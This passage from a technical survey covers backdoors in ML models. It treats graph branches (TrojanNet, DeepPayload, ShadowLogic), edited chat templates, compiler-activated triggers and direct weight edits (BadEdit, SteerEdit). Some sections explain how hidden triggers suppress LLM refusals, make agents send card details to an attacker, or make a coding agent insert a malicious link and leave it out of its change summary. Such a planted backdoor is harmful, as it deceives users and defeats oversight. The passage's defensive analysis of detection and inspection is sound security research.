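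The reference must also be available. Someone who downloads only a GGUF file still needs the checkpoint to compare it with. If the attacker controls the quantization tool, a repair that uses the same tool to requantize the model can't be trusted. Yang and colleagues exclude this case for QVec.

### Attackers who know the defence

The designers of both image-classifier repairs also tried to defeat them. EFRAP's designers trained a backdoor to work even when the user reversed the rounding. It succeeded 98.6% of the time when they reversed the rounding of every weight, but 1.7% of the time against EFRAP, which reverses the rounding of a selection of weights that the attacker hadn't prepared for. Li and colleagues tried to defeat activation correction by adding a training term that kept each layer's outputs similar before and after quantization, so that there would be less drift to correct. The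 attack succeeded 99.6% of the time without the defence and 1.7% of the time with it.

These results are encouraging but limited, since each comes from a test of one idea and neither attacker trained against a simulation of the complete defence. An attacker who can simulate TensorFlow Lite closely enough to plant a backdoor might also be able to simulate a published repair, though with more effort.

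Seo and colleagues did not test ReQOR against an attacker who knows about it, but they point out that one could try to keep the difference between the two versions small on harmless prompts, the only kind ReQOR uses. A backdoor with a secret trigger may do this even if the attacker doesn't try to, because its largest effects appear only when the trigger is present. Activation drift on clean images suggests that some trace would remain, but that evidence comes from image classifiers. The three behaviours in the ReQOR experiments all appear without a trigger.

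## Backdoors in a model's graph and packaging

The attacks described so far work by changing the weights, rounding them or adding an adapter to them. But some model files also store operations, and an attacker who can edit such a file can add a branch that detects a trigger and changes the output. The original weights stay the same, so a user who compares them with the publisher's finds no difference.

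### Detector, gate and altered output

In an ordinary image classifier, the image goes through the network and comes out as a list of scores. The backdoored version has a second path:

```
image ──┬── original network ── f(x) ──┐
        │                              ├── gate ── output
        └── detector ── h ─────────────┘
```

The detector is a small calculation whose result h is 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The gate then computes

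output = h · t + (1 − h) · f(x)

where f(x) is the original network's list of scores and t is a fixed list that the attacker has stored in the graph. Suppose the network scores a photograph 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and t is 0.01 and 0.99. Without the trigger, h is 0 and the output is still 0.9 and 0.1. With the trigger, h is 1 and the output is 0.01 and 0.99. The gate behaves like an "if" statement but needs only multiplication, addition and subtraction.

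A backdoor trained into a model has to share weights with the model's real task, so the two can interfere. Here the backdoor is separate from the task, so clean accuracy falls only when the detector fires on a clean input, and the attack fails only when the detector misses the trigger.

### An attached module and a payload for phone apps

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, attached a module called TrojanNet to finished classifiers. It has 32 neurons and reads a single patch of the image, 4 pixels by 4. It recognises patterns of 5 black and 11 white pixels, of which there are 4,368, so each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can have its own trigger. Instead of a strict gate, TrojanNet uses a weighted sum:

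0.7 × module's output + 0.3 × classifier's output

When the module recognises a pattern, it gives the attacker's class a score of 1, which adds 0.7 to that class's total, while the classifier can add at most 0.3 to its preferred class. For any other patch, the module outputs only zeros and does not change the classifier's ranking.

The attack had a 100% success rate on four image datasets and lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Poisoning the training data could not match this when the attack targeted many classes at once. On traffic signs, the success rate of poisoning fell from 97.4% with one target class to 52.3% with eight.

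Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect, two detectors that rely on gradients, did not detect TrojanNet. Tang and colleagues had also trained the module to output zeros for random pieces of ordinary photographs. Small changes to a clean image hardly affect the module's output, so the detectors have little gradient to follow. However, the attacker must place the pattern in exactly the part of the image that the module reads, which is hard to arrange when the image comes from a camera.

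In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) built a detector that recognizes a real object as the trigger. Their tool extracts the compiled model from a phone app, recovers its graph, and adds the detector and a gate. They trained the detector by pasting a few photographs of the trigger object into public images at varying sizes, angles and brightness. Training the detector requires no knowledge of the victim's model, so the same payload can be added to many models.

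Thirty people then took photographs with and without the trigger objects. The detector recognised a warning icon on a phone screen in 89.3% of the photographs that contained it, a face mask in 73.2% and a handwritten letter in 58.1%. The 93.5% success rate in the paper's abstract is the detector's accuracy over photographs with and without the icon, while the attack success rate is 89.3%. In five standard classifiers, the payload lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points and added less than 2 milliseconds per image.

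The researchers also tried the tool on 116 Android apps. Of these, 54 still ran normally with the altered model inside, including a payment app with over 100 million downloads. Of the 62 failures, 34 were apps that resist repackaging, and the rest mostly used file formats or inputs that the tool didn't support. A real attacker would also have to get the altered app or model onto other people's phones.

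### A backdoor that survives retraining from scratch

A backdoor stored in the weights disappears if a user replaces the attacker's weights by training new ones. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) instead put the backdoor in the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that programmers often copy from published code. Such a backdoor has to work with whatever weights the user's training produces.

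Their design adds a connection from the image directly to a layer near the end of the network. Fixed operations along it measure the fractions of white and black in each 3-by-3-pixel area and multiply them. In a simplified version, an all-white area gives 1 × 0 = 0, while a checkerboard of five white and four black pixels gives 5/9 × 4/9, or about 0.25. The real version exaggerates this difference, so a checkerboard produces a number large enough to overwhelm the layer, while most other images add almost nothing. Training can't weaken these operations because they contain no adjustable weights.

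To test this, the researchers backdoored classifiers by poisoning the training data, editing the weights directly or changing the architecture. All three attacks worked on CIFAR-10. The researchers then acted as a careful user might, keeping each architecture but resetting every weight to a random value and training the network to recognise 12 celebrities. They did this 50 times for each attack. It removed the two backdoors stored in the weights. With the architectural backdoor, a checkerboard in the corner of a photograph still reduced accuracy to about an eighth of its usual value, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell modestly. In one example, the retrained network labelled every photograph with the checkerboard as Will Smith.

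The attacker had not chosen Will Smith, because the added connection disturbs the network without any information about what the later weights will do. The attacker can make the network fail but can't decide which wrong answer it gives. The attack also works only if the user copies the malicious layer. Someone who takes the same standard architecture from a trusted library and trains it from scratch gets no backdoor.

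The lack of adjustable weights seems essential. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues searched automatically for backdoored architectures, nearly all the backdoors they found disappeared within a few passes of further training, because the training adjusted other weights to compensate for them.

### ShadowLogic

In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer announced ShadowLogic, a technique for adding hidden branches to models in ONNX and other formats that store a graph. In one demonstration, adding red pixels to any photograph made a ResNet classifier label it as a tench, a kind of fish. In another, the branch changed the classifier's output to "Pomeranian" whenever it was "German shepherd", so the attacker didn't have to add anything to the photograph. A third made an object detector miss people whenever a cup was also in view.

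A backdoor in a language model needs an extra step because the model runs once for every token it generates, and the software feeds in the prompt only on the first run. The added branch therefore writes a marker to the cache, which holds intermediate results between tokens, and checks for the marker on later runs. HiddenLayer used this method to make Phi-3 Mini reply to a trigger phrase with a fixed sentence.

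Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, used a similar branch to switch off refusals. They compared a model's activations on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts and took the average difference as the direction associated with refusing. When the trigger phrase appears, the added operations use this direction to suppress the refusal. On harmful requests from AdvBench, attack success rose from 0% in the original Phi-3 Mini to 62% in the altered one, and from 0% to 70% in Llama 3.2 3B. Responses took about 1.2% longer. An attacker could use the backdoor as an ordinary customer of a service that unknowingly runs the altered model.

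Schulz and colleagues describe the altered models' ordinary answers as visually indistinguishable from those of the original models. Benchmark scores and refusal rates measured without the trigger would be stronger evidence of normal behaviour.

### Who has tested persistence

HiddenLayer stated in its 2024 announcement that these backdoors persist through fine-tuning, but none of its demonstrations involved fine-tuning. In the company's later test, *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) used a small classifier that detects whether a photograph contains a person, with a red square as the trigger for "no person". They put a backdoor in one model's graph, planted another in a second model by training it on mislabelled photographs, and then fine-tuned both on clean data to compare them.

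| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor, fine-tuned on clean data | 77.4% | 100% |
| Trained backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Trained backdoor, fine-tuned on clean data | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Fine-tuning had no effect on the graph backdoor but removed the trained one, whose success rate fell to 35.7%, no higher than the rate for a classifier that never had a backdoor. Ring and Divyanshu write only that fine-tuning more than halved the trained backdoor's success and that longer fine-tuning would weaken it further. The comparison slightly favors the graph backdoor, because the trained one was weak and damaged clean accuracy from the start.

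This result makes sense because, when the trigger is present, the output is a fixed list of scores that doesn't depend on any weight, so fine-tuning has nothing to correct. The version that removes refusals may be less durable, because fine-tuning could change which direction in the model's activations corresponds to refusing. Schulz and colleagues did not test this, but they call persistence in language models plausible. The only independent evidence comes from Bober-Irizar and colleagues, who fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones and found that their architectural backdoor survived. All the fine-tuning tests therefore used image classifiers.

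A backdoor in a model's graph can survive conversion to another format, because a faithful converter reproduces the whole calculation, including the malicious part. Ring and Divyanshu converted their classifier from PyTorch, a framework used for training, to ONNX and then to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for fast execution, and the backdoor still worked. A malicious compiler could also add a backdoor branch during conversion.

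However, the backdoor lasts only as long as the graph does. Converting the weights to GGUF removes the added branch, because a GGUF file leaves the operations to the program that loads it. Loading the weights into trusted model code before fine-tuning also removes the branch. But GGUF files have an executable part of their own, the chat template.

### Chat templates

Fogel and colleagues edited templates to add a hidden instruction when the user's message contains a trigger phrase, and tested them on 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. They chose triggers that people might type anyway, such as a polite request for precision, so the attacker doesn't have to be present.

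In the main experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions with the original and the edited template, each with and without the trigger. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no trigger, and it changed very little when only the template was edited or only the trigger was present. With both, it fell to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. For example, one model said Sydney was the capital of Australia.

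Accuracy under the trigger varied widely between models. It was 0.2% for Llama 3.1 70B and 67.6% for Qwen3-4B. Fogel and colleagues argue that better instruction-followers are easier to exploit, and the Llama models fit this, since the smallest still got 19.2% right. But Qwen3-4B was much harder to mislead than the older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which got 17.2% right. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link.

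A second hidden instruction told models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. No model did so without the full attack. With the full attack, the average success rate was 90% for a visible address, 81% for one hidden in the formatting and 67% for an encoded one. The visible and hidden versions worked about equally well in four programs for running models, as expected when the change happens before the model runs.

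In the *BadTemplate* variant, where the model itself has to detect the trigger, success depends more on the model. The success rate ranged from 6% to 100% across six open models and five text-classification tasks. Outsiders can't edit the templates of commercial models, so the researchers simulated the attack on three of them by placing the instruction in the system prompt, with a success rate of at least 91%.

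### Agents with an edited template

An edited template can do more damage when the model controls tools. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on 3,868 episodes of two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. On AgentDojo, which includes banking and travel tasks, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 60.9% of triggered episodes with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, Mistral-8B used the attacker's tool in 83.0% of triggered episodes. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 33.5%, but it also chose that tool in 17.2% of episodes with a clean template, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the 33.5%.

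The researchers attribute Qwen3-8B's lower rate to the way it reasons, not to any safety property. In most of the failed attacks, the model either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. Running out of tokens is no protection, but a defender would want the model to concentrate on the user's task, whatever the reason.

Defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, did little to stop the attack. They mark or filter text from users, web pages and tools, but the template puts the attacker's instruction among the trusted ones. The researchers say the attack bypassed every defence they tested. One defence did reduce the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate task.

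Two demonstrations used unmodified agent software. In the first, the words on a mock shop's payment page acted as the trigger. In all four trials that reached this page, a shopping agent sent invented card details to the researchers' server and then completed the order normally. It sent nothing in three trials of a task that never reached payment. In the second, a coding agent built a clean web application in each of five trials without the trigger. When the developer then used a common phrase to ask for a finished version, the agent added a link to the attacker's script and left it out of its summary of the changes. There were few trials, but the benchmark results make a fluke unlikely.

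### Inspecting a graph

The added operations are all in the file, so a user can look for them, most directly by comparing the graph with that of a trusted copy of the same model. Schulz and colleagues recommend comparing graphs automatically whenever a company redeploys a model, and keeping a public registry of fingerprints for trusted graphs. A fingerprint of the weights alone would miss the attack, so the fingerprint must also cover the operations and their connections.

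A mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Optimisation tools legitimately merge, remove and reorder operations, so two conversions of one model can have different graphs even if nobody has tampered with either. Some of these tools are also unreliable. Schulz and colleagues cite a study of over 500 models in which about 9% of optimisations crashed or produced an invalid model. A user who downloads an unfamiliar architecture may also have no trusted graph to compare it with.

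Without a reference, a scanner could use an allow-list to reject any file with an operation that the stated architecture doesn't need. For example, a simple image classifier has no obvious use for a comparison or an "if". This would catch a careless attacker but could miss a backdoor built from common operations. TrojanNet uses ordinary layers and a weighted sum, the gate in DeepPayload consists of basic arithmetic, and Schulz and colleagues disguised their condition as a matrix multiplication.

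A graph's connections may reveal more than its operations. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting architectures with a direct connection from input to output, which their own backdoor needs. This rule would also catch the bypass in DeepPayload, but not the branch that changed "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian", because that branch reads the classifier's answer, not the image. Childress and colleagues describe another variant in which the hidden signal repeatedly leaves and rejoins the main path, and each step requires a different part of the trigger.

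Neither people nor existing tools have done well at finding such branches. Childress and colleagues cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added sub-graph. Li and colleagues submitted their altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs. None of the programs flagged the apps, because they mostly examine code and the attack had changed only the model. Ring and Divyanshu show HiddenLayer's commercial scanner detecting the branch in their own classifier, but one success on a known example does not show how often the scanner misses other backdoors or flags harmless models.

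### Reviewing a template

A template is readable text, so it is much easier to inspect than a graph. Fogel and colleagues' edit takes fewer than ten lines, though the whole template may run to hundreds. Hugging Face's automatic checks, which look for malware, unsafe file contents and known vulnerabilities, did not flag the models the researchers uploaded. *BadTemplate* reports the same failure. Hugging Face told Fogel and colleagues in June 2025 that it didn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

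Comparing the template with the publisher's official version reveals any edit, but many edits are legitimate. Companies add their own instructions or safety rules, and volunteers may fix formatting errors. Fogel and colleagues therefore propose scanning for code that goes through the messages, tests the user's text for a particular phrase and then inserts an instruction. They say this scan would have caught their own templates, but that an attacker could evade it by encoding the phrase or splitting up the logic.

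Asking a language model to review the template has worked poorly so far. In *BadTemplate*, GPT-4o reviewed 40 malicious templates five times each and never flagged 35 of them. It flagged the template in 7.5% of the 200 reviews, and it raised no false alarms on clean templates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

Human review may be practical despite the platform's size. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in all of Hugging Face's GGUF repositories, so the platform could review each one once and then examine only new ones. More simply, an individual user can ignore the bundled template and load the publisher's official one. That removes the backdoor even if nobody has spotted it, provided the official copy is genuine, which signatures can help verify.

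## Backdoors that appear when a model is compiled

A compiler turns a model's weights and graph into the program that runs, so that program can have a backdoor even if the weights and graph are clean. A malicious compiler can add a backdoor to any model it processes, and an honest compiler can activate a dormant one if the model's publisher has prepared the weights for it.

### From graph to machine code

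A deep-learning compiler translates a model in stages, each with its own intermediate representation, a form between the model file and machine code. The highest-level representation is a graph of large operations, where the compiler makes changes that help on any processor. One of the most useful is fusion, which merges neighbouring operations. For example, a layer may compute a million numbers, add a bias to each and then replace the negative ones with zero. If these are three separate operations, the processor has to write the numbers to memory and read them back between steps. A fused operation applies all three steps to each number before storing it.

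The compiler then "lowers" the graph, rewriting each operation as loops that specify where the data goes in memory and how cores share the work. It adapts the loops to the processor and emits machine code. TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, can leave the graph in a readable file for a runtime to interpret. It can also compile the whole model ahead of time into one binary, where the original graph is much harder to recognise.

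### How ImpNet adds a trigger detector

Clifford and colleagues modified the TVM compiler to add a trigger detector to the model's graph just before lowering it. The detector controls a gate like those attackers can add to a model file, but here the file contains neither the detector nor the gate. The training data, weights and source graph are all clean. The researchers compiled the model ahead of time so that the added branch would be hidden in the binary.

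The trigger is a pattern of repetition in which some positions in the input must hold the same value and the positions between them must hold something else. For example, the pattern 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 matches "and we ran and fell", or any other five words in which only the fourth repeats the first. In one demonstration, a content filter labeled a threatening message harmless because of the spacing of the word "and". The attacker can also hide the pattern in existing text with invisible characters, though a defender could look for those.

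For images, the trigger covers 10 by 10 pixels, each with three colour values. Every value either equals a chosen background value or differs from it by one step, which is too little for a person to see. There are 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, is therefore very unlikely to find the image trigger. A partial match has no effect on the output, so the tester can't approach the right pattern step by step. The text trigger is easier to find. Clifford and colleagues count nine possible spacings for each of seven "and"s, which gives about 4.8 million patterns. No text in Wikipedia matched the pattern they chose, so ordinary test data would miss it. But a tester who knew the style of trigger and could check 1,000 texts a second could try every pattern in about 80 minutes.

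The attack success rate was 100%, with no loss of clean accuracy and a negligible effect on speed. One would expect these results from a detector that performs an exact check instead of learning to recognise the trigger.

### Defences against a malicious compiler

Clifford and colleagues examined an infected binary of BERT, a small text model, with a reverse-engineering tool. The program's top-level structure was unchanged. One function had about 600 extra lines among 12,000, including calls to three functions whose names suggested their purpose. An attacker who distributes a compiled model could remove those names, and 114 functions in the binary already had generic names. The researchers think someone who knows the exact attack could detect it, but that detection is intractable in general.

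One proposed defense is to run the model on each input twice, adding slight random noise the second time. The noise would destroy the trigger, so two very different answers would suggest a backdoor. The two runs must stay separate, because a malicious compiler could infect a program that combined them. Running the model twice doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger with enough redundancy to survive the noise.

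A backdoor could survive even if a user compiled each layer separately, so that the compiler never processed the model's input and output together. An infected first layer could copy the trigger into an unimportant part of its output, and later layers could pass it on until the last one changed the answer. Auditing the compiler's source code would help only users who build the compiler from that source. Someone would also have to read the code line by line, because automatic tools look for errors such as faulty memory use, and the backdoor contains none.

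For safety-critical uses, Clifford and colleagues advise rejecting precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. A user who still has the clean source model can also recompile it with a trusted compiler to get a version without the backdoor.

### Why an honest compiler changes the numbers

Around 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart. The number 100,000,001 falls between two of them and rounds to 100,000,000. The order of a calculation can therefore decide its result:

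(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A compiler changes the order of operations when it fuses them, or when it splits a long sum between two cores and adds the partial sums at the end. This usually changes the result only slightly. In an example from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), two Nvidia processors add up 10,000 products that should total exactly 1. The A100 gives 0.99999994 and the H100 gives 0.99999905.

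### How DcL-BD magnifies a rounding difference

DcL-BD, the attack in the compiler study by Chen and colleagues, amplifies a tiny difference in the first layer enough to change the predicted label.

Suppose one number in the first layer is exactly 5 on every image with the trigger. After compilation it is about 5.0000005, the next value a 32-bit float can hold. On ordinary images it is always below 5. The attacker sets the bias to subtract 5, and the next operation replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is about 0.0000005 when the compiled model is given an image with the trigger, and zero otherwise. If a later layer multiplies this by 10 million, the result is about 5, which could decide the label.

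To find such a number in a real network, the attacker first adjusts the trigger until it produces larger first-layer outputs than any ordinary image. The attacker then runs the first layer compiled and uncompiled, with and without the trigger, and searches for a bias that separates the compiled, triggered case from the other three. The attacker then fine-tunes the later layers with the same four goals as in the quantization attacks on image classifiers. The compiled program doesn't provide gradients, but the attacker needs only its first-layer outputs and can train the later layers in the uncompiled model.

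The trigger is a small patch in a fixed place, so a first-layer filter that covers only the patch receives the same pixels in every triggered image. This probably explains how such a small difference can be so consistent. The bias is needed to keep the backdoor dormant until compilation. Without it, the trigger worked about 66% of the time both before and after compilation.

### Results across compilers and processors

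Chen and colleagues tested the attack on six image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's built-in compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime), each on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor. In all 36 combinations, the attack's success rate was close to random guessing before compilation. After compilation it was between 96.6% and 100%, which the paper's abstract rounds to 100%. In smaller tests, the attack also worked with two other compilers, and it succeeded 99% of the time on text classifiers.

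The original and compiled versions of the attacked models gave the same label to between 99.91% and 100% of clean test images. For classifiers without a backdoor, the figure was 99.94% to 100%, so the few mismatches in the attacked models would not look suspicious. The attack lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 3 percentage points compared with clean models, but a user would need a clean version to notice. Four backdoor detectors also gave the uncompiled attacked models scores similar to those of clean models.

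An attack prepared for one combination of compiler and processor sometimes worked on others, but Chen and colleagues could also limit it to one. One model had a 99.8% attack success rate with PyTorch's compiler on the graphics processor and about 10.8%, close to chance, in the five other settings. A tester who compiles the model for a different processor could therefore miss the backdoor.

Fine-tuning weakened the attack but did not always remove it. In three classifiers, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to 24.4%, 18.4% and 4.8%, compared with chance rates of about 10%, 10% and 1%.

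### Popular models without a planted backdoor

Chen and colleagues found natural triggers in 31 of 100 popular image models. They searched for images on which a model's two highest scores were nearly tied, so that compilation could change the label. They then replaced the least important pixels with random values for as long as compilation still changed the label at least 80% of the time, and treated the remaining pixels as the trigger.

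These triggers are much larger than a sticker. In one example, the researchers could randomise 25,373 pixels, about half of a typical 224-by-224 image, without breaking the trigger, but had to keep the rest. An attacker who can submit a digital image might use such a pattern, but it would be hard to reproduce in front of a camera. The researchers found no trigger in the other 69 models, but these may still have one, because the search started from only 100 images.

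### A particular processor as the activation condition

Möller and colleagues made a model mislabel a chosen image on one type of graphics processor and label it correctly on another. They adjusted the model until the image's two highest scores were almost equal, then tried small rearrangements and changes of the weights until the processors produced different labels. The attack worked in at least 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of processors. The exception was one network on two versions of the A100, where the results were identical and there was no difference to exploit.

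This attack needs no added pattern, but the attacker has to choose the images in advance. Success fell as the number of images grew, and the attack became ineffective with more than four. Because a near-tie is easy to disturb, a single step of fine-tuning left at most 6% of the backdoors working. Changing the batch size, the number of inputs processed together, was an unreliable defence, with success ranging from almost 100% to almost zero.

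### Language models

In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to language models with 1 to 3 billion weights. One attack trains an adapter until the right and wrong next tokens have nearly equal scores on a chosen prompt, so that compilation changes the answer. The other resembles DcL-BD and works on any prompt that contains a trigger.

The experiments tested the trigger attack on four models and four tasks with two possible answers each: choosing a tool, approving a physical action, judging a medical treatment and classifying the sentiment of a review. The main compiler setting was Inductor, which fuses operations and generates new code for the graphics processor. The experiments also tested CUDAGraphs, which records a series of operations and replays them. The table gives averages calculated from the paper's results for each model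 family.

| Compiler setting | Models | Wrong answers with trigger, before compilation | Attack success after compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductor | Llama 3.2 | 9% | 96% |
| Inductor | Qwen2.5 | 5% | 84% |
| CUDAGraphs | Llama 3.2 | 55% | 57% |
| CUDAGraphs | Qwen2.5 | 29% | 66% |

The Inductor results are good evidence that compilation can activate a backdoor in a language model. Across all 16 combinations of model and task, the attack success rate averaged 90% and ranged from 70% to 100%. The models answered every clean prompt correctly before and after compilation, but the prompts may have been easy (for example, whether 30,000 mg of aspirin is a safe treatment for a mild fever).

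The evidence for CUDAGraphs is much weaker. With the Llama models, the trigger caused almost as many wrong answers before compilation as after it. The paper's text gives an average success rate of 74% for CUDAGraphs, but the results in its table average 61%.

The trigger also consists of optimised embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Wang and colleagues don't explain how someone who can send only text would supply them. They describe the attack as contained entirely in the weights, but their procedure subtracts the bias with a hook, a piece of code attached to the layer. A user who loaded only the weights into standard model code would lose this subtraction.

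They also report one adapter that made a model comply with a harmful request after compilation, but give no success rate. The example is unconvincing because the uncompiled model also began to give the requested plan after apologising. They propose four defences, including fine-tuning and a change of numerical precision, but report no results for any of them.

### Comparing outputs before and after compilation

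A user can run the same inputs through the original and the compiled model and compare the outputs. Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards for this comparison: identical scores on every input, identical labels on every input, and identical labels on the inputs that someone has tested. Even non-malicious compilers fail the first standard, and nobody can test every input, so in practice users can check only the third.

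If the labels agree on 100 ordinary images, they probably rarely disagree on such images. But testing even a million ordinary images would provide almost no evidence about images with a trigger, because none would be in the sample.

A different problem with searching for disagreements is that clean models have them too, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) crafted images that unmodified models label differently depending on which mathematics library does the calculation. They adjusted each image towards a different label for each library until it lay between the libraries' decision boundaries. Even two runs of the same program can disagree. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) showed that parallel work on a graphics processor can change the order of additions, which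 can alter the result enough to misclassify an unmodified input near a decision boundary.

Users can catch many of these accidental changes by rechecking only the predictions whose top scores are nearly tied. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) tested this on text classifiers whose answers varied with how the software batched requests. With the thresholds for a near-tie set on separate data, recomputing 22% of the requests caught all 44 changed labels. The same check might catch attacks that depend on near-ties in the final scores. It would probably miss DcL-BD, which magnifies the difference inside the network and trains the original and compiled versions to give different answers, each by a clear margin.

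A mathematical proof about the original model doesn't rule out a backdoor in the compiled one either. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such proofs describe the theoretical network, while the deployed one rounds its results in a particular order. Existing methods for verifying compilers mainly look for logical errors, according to Chen and colleagues, so they may miss rounding differences.

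The comparison is more useful on live inputs, because the attacker eventually has to use the trigger. Wang and colleagues recommend using the tested configuration as a reference for the deployed one. Running both on every request would expose ImpNet or DcL-BD when the trigger changed the compiled model's answer. But this would take more computation than running the uncompiled model alone, so compilation would help only if the user needs a fast answer and can wait for the check.

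## Editing stored weights without training

Anyone who can write to a clean checkpoint, such as a repackager or an employee of the publisher, can add a backdoor by overwriting some of its weights, without further training. The backdoor works as soon as someone runs the edited file on an input with the trigger, and no other change is needed to activate it.

### Idle neurons and replaced paths

A neuron is a unit in a layer that adds up its weighted inputs and passes one number to the next layer. Many neurons in a trained network hardly affect the output. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) reused some of them to detect a trigger.

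Suppose a neuron in a traffic-sign classifier adds the brightness of two corner pixels, subtracts 1.5 and replaces negative results with zero. It outputs 0.5 when both pixels have the maximum brightness of 1, and zero on almost every ordinary photograph. The attacker sets the weight between this neuron and the "speed limit" score to 10, so two bright pixels add 5 to that score. The scores don't change when the neuron outputs zero. Fine-tuning on clean photographs won't remove the backdoor, because training adjusts a weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, which here is the neuron's output of zero.

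In tests on four kinds of image network, handcrafted backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points. On CIFAR-10, 50 sample images were enough for 100% success, while an attack that poisoned the training data needed at least 1,000. After fine-tuning on clean images, the handcrafted backdoors still succeeded at least 88% of the time.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, applied the idea to language models that work as agents. They calculated new weights for seven idle neurons in an 8-billion-weight model, then refined them with a few hundred training steps on those neurons alone. With 23 examples, the model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the others. A 27-billion-weight model produced it in 51% of sessions with the trigger when given 23 examples,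 and in 83.7% when given about 2,400. These rates come from checking the models' predictions on recorded sessions, not from letting the models act.

An attacker who knows only a model's architecture can also write a backdoor into its weights. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained a tiny network to output a large number when an image contains the trigger and a number near zero otherwise. They copied its weights over a narrow path through the victim model, removed the path's connections to neighbouring units and connected its output to the target class. The same replacement works on every model with that architecture.

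Median attack success was above 99% on all the networks tested. In VGG-16, the replaced path took up less than 0.05% of the model, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.24 points. MobileNet-V2, a much smaller network with less spare capacity, lost 9.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 on ImageNet.

### A small update that links a trigger to an output

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats a backdoor in a language model as a piece of knowledge to insert. It describes part of each layer as a kind of lookup table, which multiplies a list of numbers k, called the key, by a table of weights W to get the value Wk. The key for "the capital of France", for example, would retrieve a value that makes "Paris" more likely. BadEdit makes a small update to W so that the trigger's key retrieves a value that leads to the attacker's output. The trigger's key varies with the surrounding words,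 so the researchers calculated it from several sentences.

BadEdit needed 15 examples and two minutes to backdoor GPT2-XL, and it changed about 2% of the model's 1.5 billion weights. Fine-tuning the whole model on poisoned data took 67,349 examples and over two hours, and did much more damage to unrelated skills. On one set of questions about conversations, the original model gave exact answers 44.5% of the time, compared with 44.3% after BadEdit and 31.6% after poisoned fine-tuning.

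BadEdit's success rate was close to 100% on most tasks. Fine-tuning the edited models on all the clean training data for a task still left the rate at 99.9% or higher for GPT2-XL and at 85% to 89% for the larger GPT-J.

### Keeping the edit away from ordinary inputs

Edits that link a trigger to a word such as "Sure" are less reliable for making a chat model carry out harmful requests, because the model may agree and then refuse a sentence later. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, ACL 2026) presents SteerEdit, a method that instead pushes the model's activations in a direction that leads from refusal to compliance, as the graph attack of Schulz and colleagues does.

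If Δ is the update to the weights, the edited layer computes

(W + Δ)k = Wk + Δk

The attacker wants Δk to equal αz when k comes from the trigger, where z is the compliance direction and α is the strength of the push. For every ordinary key, including those from harmful requests without the trigger, Δk should be zero.

Suppose each key contains two numbers, which are always equal on ordinary inputs, as in (2, 2). If one row of Δ is (1, −1), multiplying it by (2, 2) gives 2 − 2 = 0, and every other ordinary key also gives zero. If the trigger's key is (3, 1), the product is 3 − 1 = 2, so this row changes the layer's output only when the trigger is present.

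The null space is the set of all rows that give zero for every ordinary key. SteerEdit keeps an update inside it by multiplying the update by a projection matrix, which removes the part that would affect ordinary keys. In the example, the projection turns a proposed row of (2, 0) into (1, −1).

Real keys don't fit this pattern exactly. An ordinary key of (2.1, 1.9) would give 0.2 instead of zero. SteerEdit finds the directions in which a sample of ordinary keys varies least and treats that variation as zero. The edit therefore has almost no effect on inputs like those in the sample, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be weaker for other inputs.

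They tested SteerEdit on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that counts an answer only if it gives real help.

| Model | Original, no trigger | Edited, no trigger | Edited, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
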